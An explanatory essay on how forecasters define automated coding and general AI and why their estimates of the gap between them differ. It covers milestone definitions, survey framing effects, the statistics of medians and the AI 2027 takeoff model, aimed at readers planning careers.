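# From Fully Automated Coding to General AI: Why Estimates of the Gap Differ, and How to Plan a Career Around Them

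## What counts as automated software production, and what counts as general AI?

AI systems have become good at writing software, and some forecasters expect them to take over software production entirely within a few years. Someone thinking of changing careers will want to know how soon AI would take over other work if that happened. That worry lay behind a 2023 forum exchange about whether to enter software engineering, and forecasters' answers still range from months to decades. They disagree about the gap, which is the time between full automation of software production and general AI (often called AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do.

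Programming matters especially in these forecasts because AI is itself software, so a company whose AI does all its coding may be able to improve that AI faster and reach general AI sooner. Forecasters disagree about how strong this effect is, but much of their disagreement is about where the gap starts and ends. The gap is far longer if it runs from when AI can write code that passes its tests to when machines have replaced nearly every worker than if it runs from when AI can do everything a senior engineer does to when it can do any job at a computer.

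### The milestones

The most precise set of milestones comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The group has mostly stopped using the term AGI in its own work and defines narrower milestones instead. The tests in the right-hand column come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and apply to an AI hypothetically placed in the world as it was at the end of 2025.

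| Milestone | In plain words | Test in the group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all the work of AI research, which makes human researchers unnecessary to it | The AI qualifies as an AC and, using 1% of the computing power, matches the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher |
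| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts at almost every kind of cognitive work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

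Research taste means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. TED-AI comes closest to a precise definition of general AI, though its wording varies slightly. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The model behind these milestones mainly tracks how far AI can automate and speed up AI research. It estimates general ability only by converting from research ability, and the AI Futures Project itself calls that conversion very rough. A career changer who wants to know about accountancy or law is therefore relying on the least developed part of the model.

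An AI can pass the AC test while human engineers are still better at some of the work. The test compares two losses, losing the people and losing the AI, and asks which is worse. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states it in just that form. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has worked out a more general version on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with three thresholds that apply to any sector:

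- *Adequacy* is the first time machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming is nowhere near it. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply a farm's output, but if nobody could work on farms the machines would sit idle and the harvest would be nil.
- *Parity* is the first point when getting rid of the AIs would slow a sector more than getting rid of all the humans. Put concretely, the field would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by dismissing all its human workers.
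- *Supremacy* is the point when removing the humans raises output. Chess is already there, since a human partner can only get in a computer's way.

AC is effectively parity for coding. Anyone who takes "full automation" to mean supremacy will date it later and find a shorter gap between it and general AI. Cotra's own definition of full automation of AI research falls between parity and supremacy. It is met when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. She also warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

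### Reading a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a spread of dates. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10% chance of having happened, the median is the date by which it has a 50% chance, and the 90th percentile is the date by which it has a 90% chance. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. He has since moved his dates earlier. In the 2025 forecast, five years separate the 10th percentile from the median, and more than fifty separate the median from the 90th. Such a distribution is right-skewed, meaning it has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the average later than the median.

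The single most likely year (the mode) can also come well before the median, and readers often confuse the two. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. To find the median length of the gap between AC and TED-AI, a forecaster has to estimate the length directly, or simulate many possible futures and measure the gap in each one. Subtracting the median date for AC from the median date for TED-AI does not generally give the same answer.

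These forecasts often use two measures of AI ability. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

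The second measure is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the calculations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, AC arrives at some level of effective compute. For a long time, the project estimated that level by extending the trend in time horizons.

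Nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation. In 2025 Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic were forecasting a "superhuman coder", a more demanding predecessor of AC. Both were looking at the same graph, but Lifland thought such a coder would need a time horizon of about 10 years, with a plausible range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic thought about six weeks would be enough. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had concluded that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to AC, and had begun to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

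### Writing code and producing software

These numbers depend on how one defines a software engineer's job. In the narrow sense, producing software means turning a specification into code that passes its tests. The whole job also includes finding out what users need, which they often cannot say, and choosing between a quick solution and one that will last. Engineers must keep the old system running, too, and debate with colleagues whether to replace it.

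Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, complains in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that popular accounts reduce the profession to "the undergrad programming part", which means writing a small function from a given specification. In the study he led, the job also includes migrating millions of lines of code from one language to another, finding bugs that appear only when several processes run at once, documenting decade-old code, and reviewing other people's changes. This list still describes the job, although the study's findings about the limits of AI date from mid-2025 and are out of date.

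If "software production" means all of this, an AI that can do it must already understand people, weigh conflicting aims and plan over years. That is most of what general AI requires, so the gap shrinks by definition. If it means writing code that passes tests, AI could do it while still poor at nearly everything else, and the gap could be long.

The AI Futures Project's coding milestones are closer to the narrow sense. The definition of the superhuman coder covered implementing experiments but explicitly excluded coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. AC concerns the coding staff of an AI company, whose work differs from that of a developer at a bank or a hospital. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long some of the steps from narrow to broad would take. One was the step from projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests to projects with only a vague description. At the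 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic estimated that this step would take 3 months and Lifland 6, with a range from under one month to 45. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated 18 months.

Size is the other dimension. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that a large project cannot be broken down into small ones, using two of its author's own projects as examples. The first was Writely, which became Google Docs. Three people built an early version in about four months, or one person-year. They could hold the whole system in their heads, fixed problems as they came up and put off anything difficult. The second was Scalyr, a system for searching the records that large web applications generate, which took roughly 100 person-years. Its engineers had to look at a month of faults and find the one change that would remove a whole category of them. When the biggest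 customer left, they had to rethink the product and plan several years of work around a new strength. The author says he could not have done this when he built Writely. Each piece of work also taught the person who did it something about the rest of the system, and an AI that forgets everything when its task ends would lose that knowledge.

In late 2025 the leading models had a 50% time horizon of about two hours. Reaching 100 person-years takes about 16 more doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the long-run rate at the time, AI reaches that level around the start of 2035. At the faster recent rate of one every four months, it does so in the early 2030s. The author adds a few years at the slower rate for going from a 50% success rate to full competence, and warns that the whole estimate depends on a single graph.

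The opposing view is that long projects require the same skills as medium ones, applied repeatedly. If an AI can break up a problem and notice and correct its mistakes, there is no obvious reason why it could complete month-long projects but not longer ones. On this view, each doubling of the project length an AI can handle comes more easily than the last.

Evidence from 2026 favours the opposing view for one kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. With an hour or two of written guidance from him and occasional nudges, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. Both projects were easy to verify, meaning that a computer can check the result automatically with little compute. The AI writes tests, then improves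 the program against them until its budget runs out, and a bad decision does little harm because the tests expose it. For tasks of this kind that need no new ideas, Greenblatt estimated a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years as of March 2026, which he thought was about 20 times longer than on METR's own tasks.

So the estimate in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* was much too slow for work of this kind. But the weaknesses Greenblatt reports are familiar from Scalyr. The code was of low quality, the AI set its priorities badly and lost sight of the larger purpose, and its poor judgment was often the main obstacle on loosely specified work. Where work is easy to check, the size of a project was a smaller barrier than the essay assumed. AI still lacks the judgment that large projects need, and is improving more slowly there. Two forecasters could therefore give dates years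 apart for the automation of software production and both be right, if one uses the narrow meaning and the other the broad one.

Under the broad meaning, it isn't clear that automated software production would come before general AI. A reader who does research on language models commented under the Second Thoughts essay that a typical research project lasts three or four months and seldom more than nine, which would make AI research easier to automate than the whole of software engineering. This is one person's experience, but if it holds, AI could take over AI research while people still run the largest software projects. If the gap to general AI is measured from when the last of those projects is automated, it might be zero.

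### What general AI has to include

General AI is defined just as loosely. TED-AI covers cognitive work, and its test counts only jobs that people can do remotely, so an AI could pass it and still be unable to wire a house. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra expects AI to outdo the best experts at every task on a computer first, and thinks the automation of physical work could follow within a year or two. On Planned Obsolescence, she also separates AI research from AI production. Production includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems, so it requires robots and mines as well as ideas.

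Other definitions are less demanding. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it performs *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields. An AI could meet that standard and still be unable to do the work of many occupations.

What AI can do also differs from what employers use it for. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an OpenAI benchmark on which a model matched industry experts shortly after the benchmark's release, while the effects on the economy remained muted. Benchmarks need clean tasks with definite answers, and most jobs are messier. When a worker might be laid off depends on when employers adopt AI, which may be years after it is able to do the work.

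Forecasters also use other end points. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things that people mean by "timelines", including the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people can therefore compare dates without noticing that they mean different events.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

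The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, though now dated, shows most clearly how much the end point matters. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues answered its questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable by the same standard. The survey asked both groups to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

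Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet the two dates are about 70 years apart, and the surveys of 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The questions about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. The preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that "occupations" may have brought physical work to mind, or that respondents may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. This last misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 2116 figure as requiring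 economic deployment, which the wording of the question rules out.

A second framing effect comes from the question format rather than the definition. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the years ("when will the chance be 50%?"). The others received fixed years and named the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Effects this large make the 2047 estimate a weak guide to what AI researchers believed even in 2023.

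The survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The preprint sorts their answers into standard job families, and the most common was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. That family includes mathematicians as well as software developers, so the count doesn't measure views on programming alone. Still, the combined forecast in the same survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a whole payment processing website from scratch. The survey's answers for the narrow and broad meanings of software work are generations apart.

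No later survey of AI researchers had matched it in scale by early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, but smaller and different groups have answered since:

- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who faced the same definition about tasks. Half of them expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040. They were mostly people early in careers in AI, with views common among those who worry about its safety, so the difference from 2047 reflects who answered as well as when.
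- In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on its panel of experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The figure that drew attention was 23% for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. At first the report presented it as a plain probability. In fact the experts had estimated what share of the panel would *say*, in 2030, that rapid progress was the closest match, and the institute corrected the wording.
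- Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people about their own jobs. Over half of the staff at the AI company Anthropic thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four fifths or more of the work they do now, against 5% of US workers.

These groups and the researchers of 2023 all answered slightly different questions, except that Epoch AI's forecasters shared the wording about tasks.

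### AI coding in late 2026

If automated software production means only writing code, AI already does much of it. In the essay *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience reports last writing code by hand in late 2025. The programmer still creates and ships software, but AI writes the code.

Coding was not yet fully automated by August 2026, by the AI Futures Project's measure. That measure is uplift, which is how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the project estimated coding uplift at about 2 at that time, and thought that AC would correspond to about 20. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at 4 in an internal survey in April, though people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

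Since then, the evidence of acceleration has grown stronger. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making overall AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this so soon, and because of it they now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz puts the chance a little below 50%.

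## How long do forecasters expect the gap to be?

Most forecasters publish a date for each milestone without estimating the gap between them. The few who have estimated the gap mostly put the median at around two or three years, and most of them see a sizeable chance that it will last far longer.

Forecasters measure the gap from different starting points. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures it from when AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project both start from the Automated Coder (AC) in the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts from parity in AI research, which covers researchers as well as programmers. Forecasts on the site Metaculus start from a "weak" form of AGI.

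Other forecasters give only dates. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark does this in *Automating AI Research* (2026), as do Lifland and colleagues in their November 2026 update. Greenblatt quotes two of Ajeya Cotra's dates, and Mowshowitz reports one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ege Erdil's 2025 essay for Epoch AI gives the longest estimate.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | From | To | Estimate |
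|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* | 2023 | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do 100% of them | 25% within 1 year, 50% within 3, 80% within 10 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AC | Superintelligence (ASI) | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | April 2026 | Parity in AI research | TED-AI | Median about 1.75 years, if parity comes before 2035 |
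| Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | August 2026 | AC | TED-AI | At least 25% within 2 years, 50% within 5, 75% within 10 |
| 357 forecasters, Metaculus | 2026 | "Weak" AGI | First superintelligent AI | Median 28 months, middle half from 8 to 117 months |
| Cotra, quoted by Redwood Research | By April 2026 | Parity in AI research (median early 2030) | Parity in AI production (median mid-2032) | Medians about 2.5 years apart |
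| Clark | May 2026 | Date of forecast | AI research with no humans involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Date of forecast | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), then TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027, TED-AI 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, reported by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Date of forecast | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil, Epoch AI | 2025 | Date of forecast | Full automation of remote work | Median about 20 years, so around 2045 |

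### The estimates that measure an interval

Lifland's two figures are for reaching superintelligence. General AI can hardly come later than that, so he must give at least the same chances of reaching TED-AI, the level of top human experts, within one and three years. The project's model, run with his settings, gave 26% and 43% for superintelligence. He raised both numbers, partly because the model leaves out what AI could do to speed up chip-making and the wider economy. That still left a 40% chance that superintelligence would take more than three years. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from the same project, had predicted a faster rise to superintelligence. The December model gave only a 38% chance of a rise as fast as that forecast's median.

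Halstead's is the only estimate that covers exactly the stretch from AC to TED-AI. He capped the gap in three quarters of the model's simulated futures: a quarter at two years, a quarter at five and a quarter at ten. The minimum chances in his row follow from those caps, whatever the model produces. His reason for the caps is again hardware. He thinks a gap of five years or more becomes quite unlikely once AI helps to design and make chips. He also set a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of the futures, to allow for delays that nobody has thought to model. The project had recently found one such delay. A better algorithm has no effect until somebody trains a new AI with it, and earlier versions of the model had left out the training time.

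Greenblatt measures his 1.75 years from research parity, which he expects later than automated coding (AC). A reader pointed out under the post that he gives AC better odds than research parity in every year, so his gap from AC should be longer than 1.75 years. His definition of TED-AI is also a little stricter than the AI Futures Project's, because it requires the AI to beat the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research, excluding physical work. He doesn't hold the numbers firmly, and says he moved his dates later by a moderate amount in the week before publishing.

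The Metaculus forecast has the widest spread. Forecasters put a quarter of their probability on less than about 8 months and another quarter on more than 117 months, nearly ten years. The median for the question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* by the user casens, was 42 months in November 2024 and has since fallen by a third. A related Metaculus question covers the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle". In October 2025 its median was 22 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 5 to 159 months.

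Several of these medians are close to two years, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had worked independently. Greenblatt adopted the AI Futures Project's milestones so that readers could compare the two sets of forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the project, adjusted one of his inputs towards the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. He has also said that he doesn't trust the project's model all that much on when AC arrives, and trusts it even less on what follows. In December 2025 he thought that disputes about how to model the period after AC mattered more than any evidence likely to appear within a year.

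According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest reason its forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about what follows AC is how fast each thinks AI gains research taste as effective compute grows. In August 2026, Kokotajlo set this rate at 3 on the model's scale, Halstead at 2.69 and Lifland at 2.3. Kokotajlo's higher rate gives a shorter gap.

Almost all the short estimates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation but mostly not for an aggressive government response, and adds that this may be a mistake. Lifland and colleagues predict SAR for 2027 and, in the same post, urge a pause that would make the gap longer than they forecast.

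### The estimates that give only a date

The November forecast implies a short gap without stating one. TED-AI can do nearly all cognitive work, including AI research, so it should not arrive before SAR. Anyone who gives TED-AI a 35% chance before 2028 must therefore think that, if SAR arrives by the end of 2027, there is at least a 35% chance that TED-AI does too, in which case the gap would be about a year at most. For someone who gives TED-AI a 65% chance, the figure is at least 65%. These numbers are much more aggressive than Lifland's from a year earlier, and the group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's autumn estimate of Anthropic's pace. Greenblatt, Cotra and Clark gave their figures in the table before that estimate came out.

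On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects fast progress after parity in AI research, because the field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of today's thousands. She thinks this would take AI research to supremacy, the point where human researchers only get in the way, within another year. Her second date, for AI production, covers much more than general AI as most people mean it, because it includes physical work. Greenblatt's nearest equivalent also includes winning wars, and his medians are later, at early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production and conflict. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra said that an even more demanding milestone, AI that could keep itself going without any people, was more likely than not within ten years.

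Clark thinks today's AI can automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, so on his view the gap may already have begun. He isn't sure how much of AI research it can do. He forecasts when an AI could plausibly build its own successor without help. He doesn't expect this in 2026, though he thinks a small-scale demonstration could come within a year or two. He argues that AI research occasionally produces an idea that changes the field, but that most progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He concedes that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but bets that it can advance itself without them, only more slowly. An AI that could build its successor would still not be general AI, so his forecast covers only part of the gap.

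In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same progress in coding. Software engineering is only one part of AI research, and as AI takes it over, staff spend less of their time on it. The remaining work could include messy projects with no clear measure of success, and Wiblin thinks AI's ability at these could easily lag its coding by many years. Clark and Wiblin agree on what AI can do now but differ over how much of the remaining work resembles what it has already mastered.

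Erdil's median of 20 years is the longest in the table, but it is not an extreme view. He says most people in the world would find it quite aggressive, and notes that economists such as William Nordhaus think the most transformative AI could be over 100 years away. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish detailed milestones than people who don't, so a table of published estimates probably overrepresents short gaps. Erdil's figure also counts from 2025 rather than from automated coding. If he expected automating coding to take 15 of those 20 years, the remaining five-year gap would be shorter than in some of the AI Futures Project's cautious scenarios.

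The AI Futures Project calculated in August that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept moving at three quarters of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil's date of 2045 is about 18 years later, but neither the project nor Erdil has forecast a gap of that length. The figure combines the project's optimism about coding with Erdil's caution about everything else, and Erdil rejects most of the beliefs behind the mid-2027 date.

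### Why subtracting medians gives the wrong gap

Subtracting one median date from another can give a misleading estimate of the gap, even when both dates come from the same person. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose milestone A has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 12. Milestone B then has a 60% chance of taking 1 more year and a 40% chance of taking 11 more, however long A took. The median wait for A is 2 years and the median gap is 1 year, which add up to 3 years. But the chance that B arrives within 3 years is only 36% (60% of 60%), because both stages have to be short.

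| Wait for A | Gap from A to B | Total wait for B | Chance if the two are independent | Chance if short waits always go with short gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 36% | 60% |
| 2 years | 11 years | 13 years | 24% | 0% |
| 12 years | 1 year | 13 years | 24% | 0% |
| 12 years | 11 years | 23 years | 16% | 40% |

If the two stages are independent, the median wait for B is 13 years. The medians for A and B are then 11 years apart, although the gap from A to B will probably last only 1 year. Each stage will probably be quick, but there is a 64% chance that at least one is slow, which is enough to make B late.

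The result changes if short waits always go with short gaps. B then has a 60% chance of arriving after 3 years, so its median drops to 3 years and the medians are 1 year apart, which is the true median gap. The link between the two stages doesn't have to be perfect, because the median for B falls from 13 years to 3 once more than five in six of the short waits lead to short gaps. Real forecasts are spread smoothly over many dates, so the median would move in the same direction, but gradually.

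Averages do add up, whether or not the stages are linked. The average wait for A is 6 years and the average gap is 5, so the average wait for B is 11. But the 5-year average describes the gap poorly, because the gap will probably last one year.

Greenblatt's forecasts are right-skewed too, so adding one wait to another compounds the tails and pushes the later median further out. His 1.75 years also excludes cases where research parity comes after 2035. He thinks later arrivals tend to go with longer gaps, so excluding them shortens the median further. For someone reading in 2026, the 1.75 years is an estimate of how long they would have once AI reached parity, if it did so in the next several years, while the 3.5 years doesn't measure the length of the gap.

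In 2026, the median Metaculus forecasts were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for a "general AI system", about 38 months later. Yet the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to *superintelligence*, which ought to take at least as long, was 28 months. Differences in who answered may partly explain this, since the two questions about dates drew over 1,800 forecasters each and the question about the interval drew 357. The definitions may not match exactly either. But forecasts with long tails can also produce this result without anyone contradicting themselves, and both dates have such tails. For the general system, the earlier quartile is about two and a half years before the median and the later one is about six years after it.

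### Does an early start go with a short gap?

The result in this example depends heavily on whether the two waits are linked. Greenblatt thinks they are, and says he would expect a shorter gap to TED-AI if research parity came in mid-2028.

The usual reason is that the same conditions would speed up both stages. If AI's help speeds up research a lot, automated coding arrives sooner and the gap after it is shorter. Both milestones are near if today's methods are already close to what general AI requires, and both may be far off if those methods lack something basic.

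The AI Futures Project found this link in its model. Its researchers compared how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes with how long the previous one took, once AI research is fully automated and if only research taste is improving. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling took less than about 70% as long as the last, which leads to very rapid progress. The share was 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027.

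The doubling from 17% to 35% reflects what the modellers believe more than how AI behaves. Part of it arises because some settings strengthen the effect of automation both before and after coding is automated. The researchers added the rest by assuming that AI which improves quickly at coding will tend to improve quickly at research taste. The assumption is reasonable, and forecasters also apply it to new evidence. When early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, Halstead took this as a sign that human-level coding was also closer than he had thought. But nobody has yet observed a gap, so the prediction that gaps are shorter when coding is automated early can't be checked.

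Kokotajlo isn't sure that they do. In December 2025 he described an argument for the opposite link, in which a later AC leads to a shorter gap. If AC takes until, say, 2040, companies will have spent the years until then accumulating chips. The first method to achieve AC is also likely to be inefficient, since it will have relied on all that hardware. AI researchers would then have enormous computing power for their experiments and plenty of inefficiency to remove, so progress could be extremely fast. In the made-up example, if every long wait for A led to a short gap, the medians for A and B would again be 11 years apart, as they were with no link.

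Kokotajlo offered this as a doubt he wanted to think about more, and it applies mainly if AC arrives late. It implies that someone who sees AC fail to arrive by 2035 shouldn't count on a long gap afterwards. Its main implication for an AC in 2027 is that the next stage could be slower, because companies would have less computing power for experiments than they would a decade later.

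## By what steps would automated coding lead to general AI?

Short estimates of the gap rely on a chain of events inside an AI company. AI takes over the coding, so researchers can build experiments faster, which speeds up research. The faster research produces AI with enough research taste to choose the experiments too. The company can then do research without people, and its AI keeps improving until it also matches experts in other fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He thinks automating research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

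Each step makes its own assumption:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding, and researchers get their experiments built faster | The code AI can write is the code AI researchers need |
| AI research speeds up | Writing code was holding research back, and the company has the computing power to run more experiments |
| AI acquires research taste | Developers can train taste, even though a research decision may take months to prove right or wrong |
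| Research runs without people | Coding and taste together cover the whole job |
| Progress stays fast or accelerates | AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder |
| General ability follows | Skill at AI research carries over to other work, or AI researchers can find out how to teach the rest |

If one of these assumptions fails, companies will keep buying chips and hiring people, so general AI could still arrive, but it would take longer. AI could also skip a step. In the takeoff forecast for AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding would already be as good as the best human researchers at everything else in AI research. One of their reasons was that people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines.

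### AI 2027: human years divided by a speed-up

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the April 2025 forecast, but that forecast's method is the easiest to follow. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. They then estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without using that AI and with no more computing power than before. They divided that time by their estimate of how many times faster the work would go with AI's help.

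The forecast has three gaps. The first is from the superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which in this version also had to be 30 times faster than the best human researcher and 30 times more numerous than the company's research staff. The second is from the SAR to a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. The third is from there to superintelligence in every field.

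| Gap | Time for humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, unless the coder is already a SAR | 5 to 25 times | About 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

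The speed-up grows because the AI improves as it crosses the gap. At a constant speed-up of 25 times, 19 years of human work would take nine months, and at a constant 250 times it would take less than one month. With the speed-up rising exponentially from 25 to 250, it takes between three and four months. This is how 118 years of human research becomes about one year in the forecast.

The 4-year estimate for the first gap is a judgment about what the coder might lack. If it only needed new training exercises, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people could build them in about two years. They allowed about five years if the exercises also needed much more computing power, or if the coder's weakness was a scientific problem, such as learning from far less data. They did not expect such a problem to take decades, because game-playing AI had overcome several similar obstacles in roughly one decade.

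The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns, with AI's research ability improving by the same factor each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace would produce AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that 5 more would bring it up to the best. The total therefore has to grow by half, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by half twice, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. The result depends heavily on the 5-year estimate. If going from median to best took 10 years, the next gap would take humans 60.

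The speed-ups are even less certain. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times faster, but its overall speed-up in the forecast is only 5, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what to try. For SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied together every advantage they could think of and got 417, which they thought was too high. Two other methods, which relied on small surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. In one of these surveys, eight of their friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there, rather than average. The median answer was about six times faster. The speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 extrapolate from such answers to AI that is better than any researcher the respondents had met.

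Kokotajlo and Lifland gave wide ranges for the human times. Their 80% range for the last gap was 2.4 to a million years, so their range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. But they treated the speed-ups as known, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. The professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected both gaps they estimated to take longer, about half a year for the first and a year for the second.

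For someone in accountancy or law, the step that matters most is a small part of the last gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the jump from superhuman AI research to superhuman work of every kind would be about half as large as the one before it, because much of the skill would transfer. At speed-ups of 250 times or more, a jump of that size would take weeks. The forecast date for AI taking over other professions therefore depends on one brief judgment about how much skill would transfer, with almost no data behind it.

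### The AI Futures Model: one loop in three stages

The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 has no separate guess for each gap. A single set of equations runs from the present day to superintelligence. The main inputs are coding labour (human and AI), experiment compute and research taste. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. In simplified form:

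- research effort = experiments run × research taste
- growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β
- effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were zero, a constant research effort would improve software at a constant percentage rate. Because it is above zero, the company has to put in more effort as its software improves to keep the same pace. Higher effective compute in turn raises research effort, because it produces AI that does more of the coding and has better taste.

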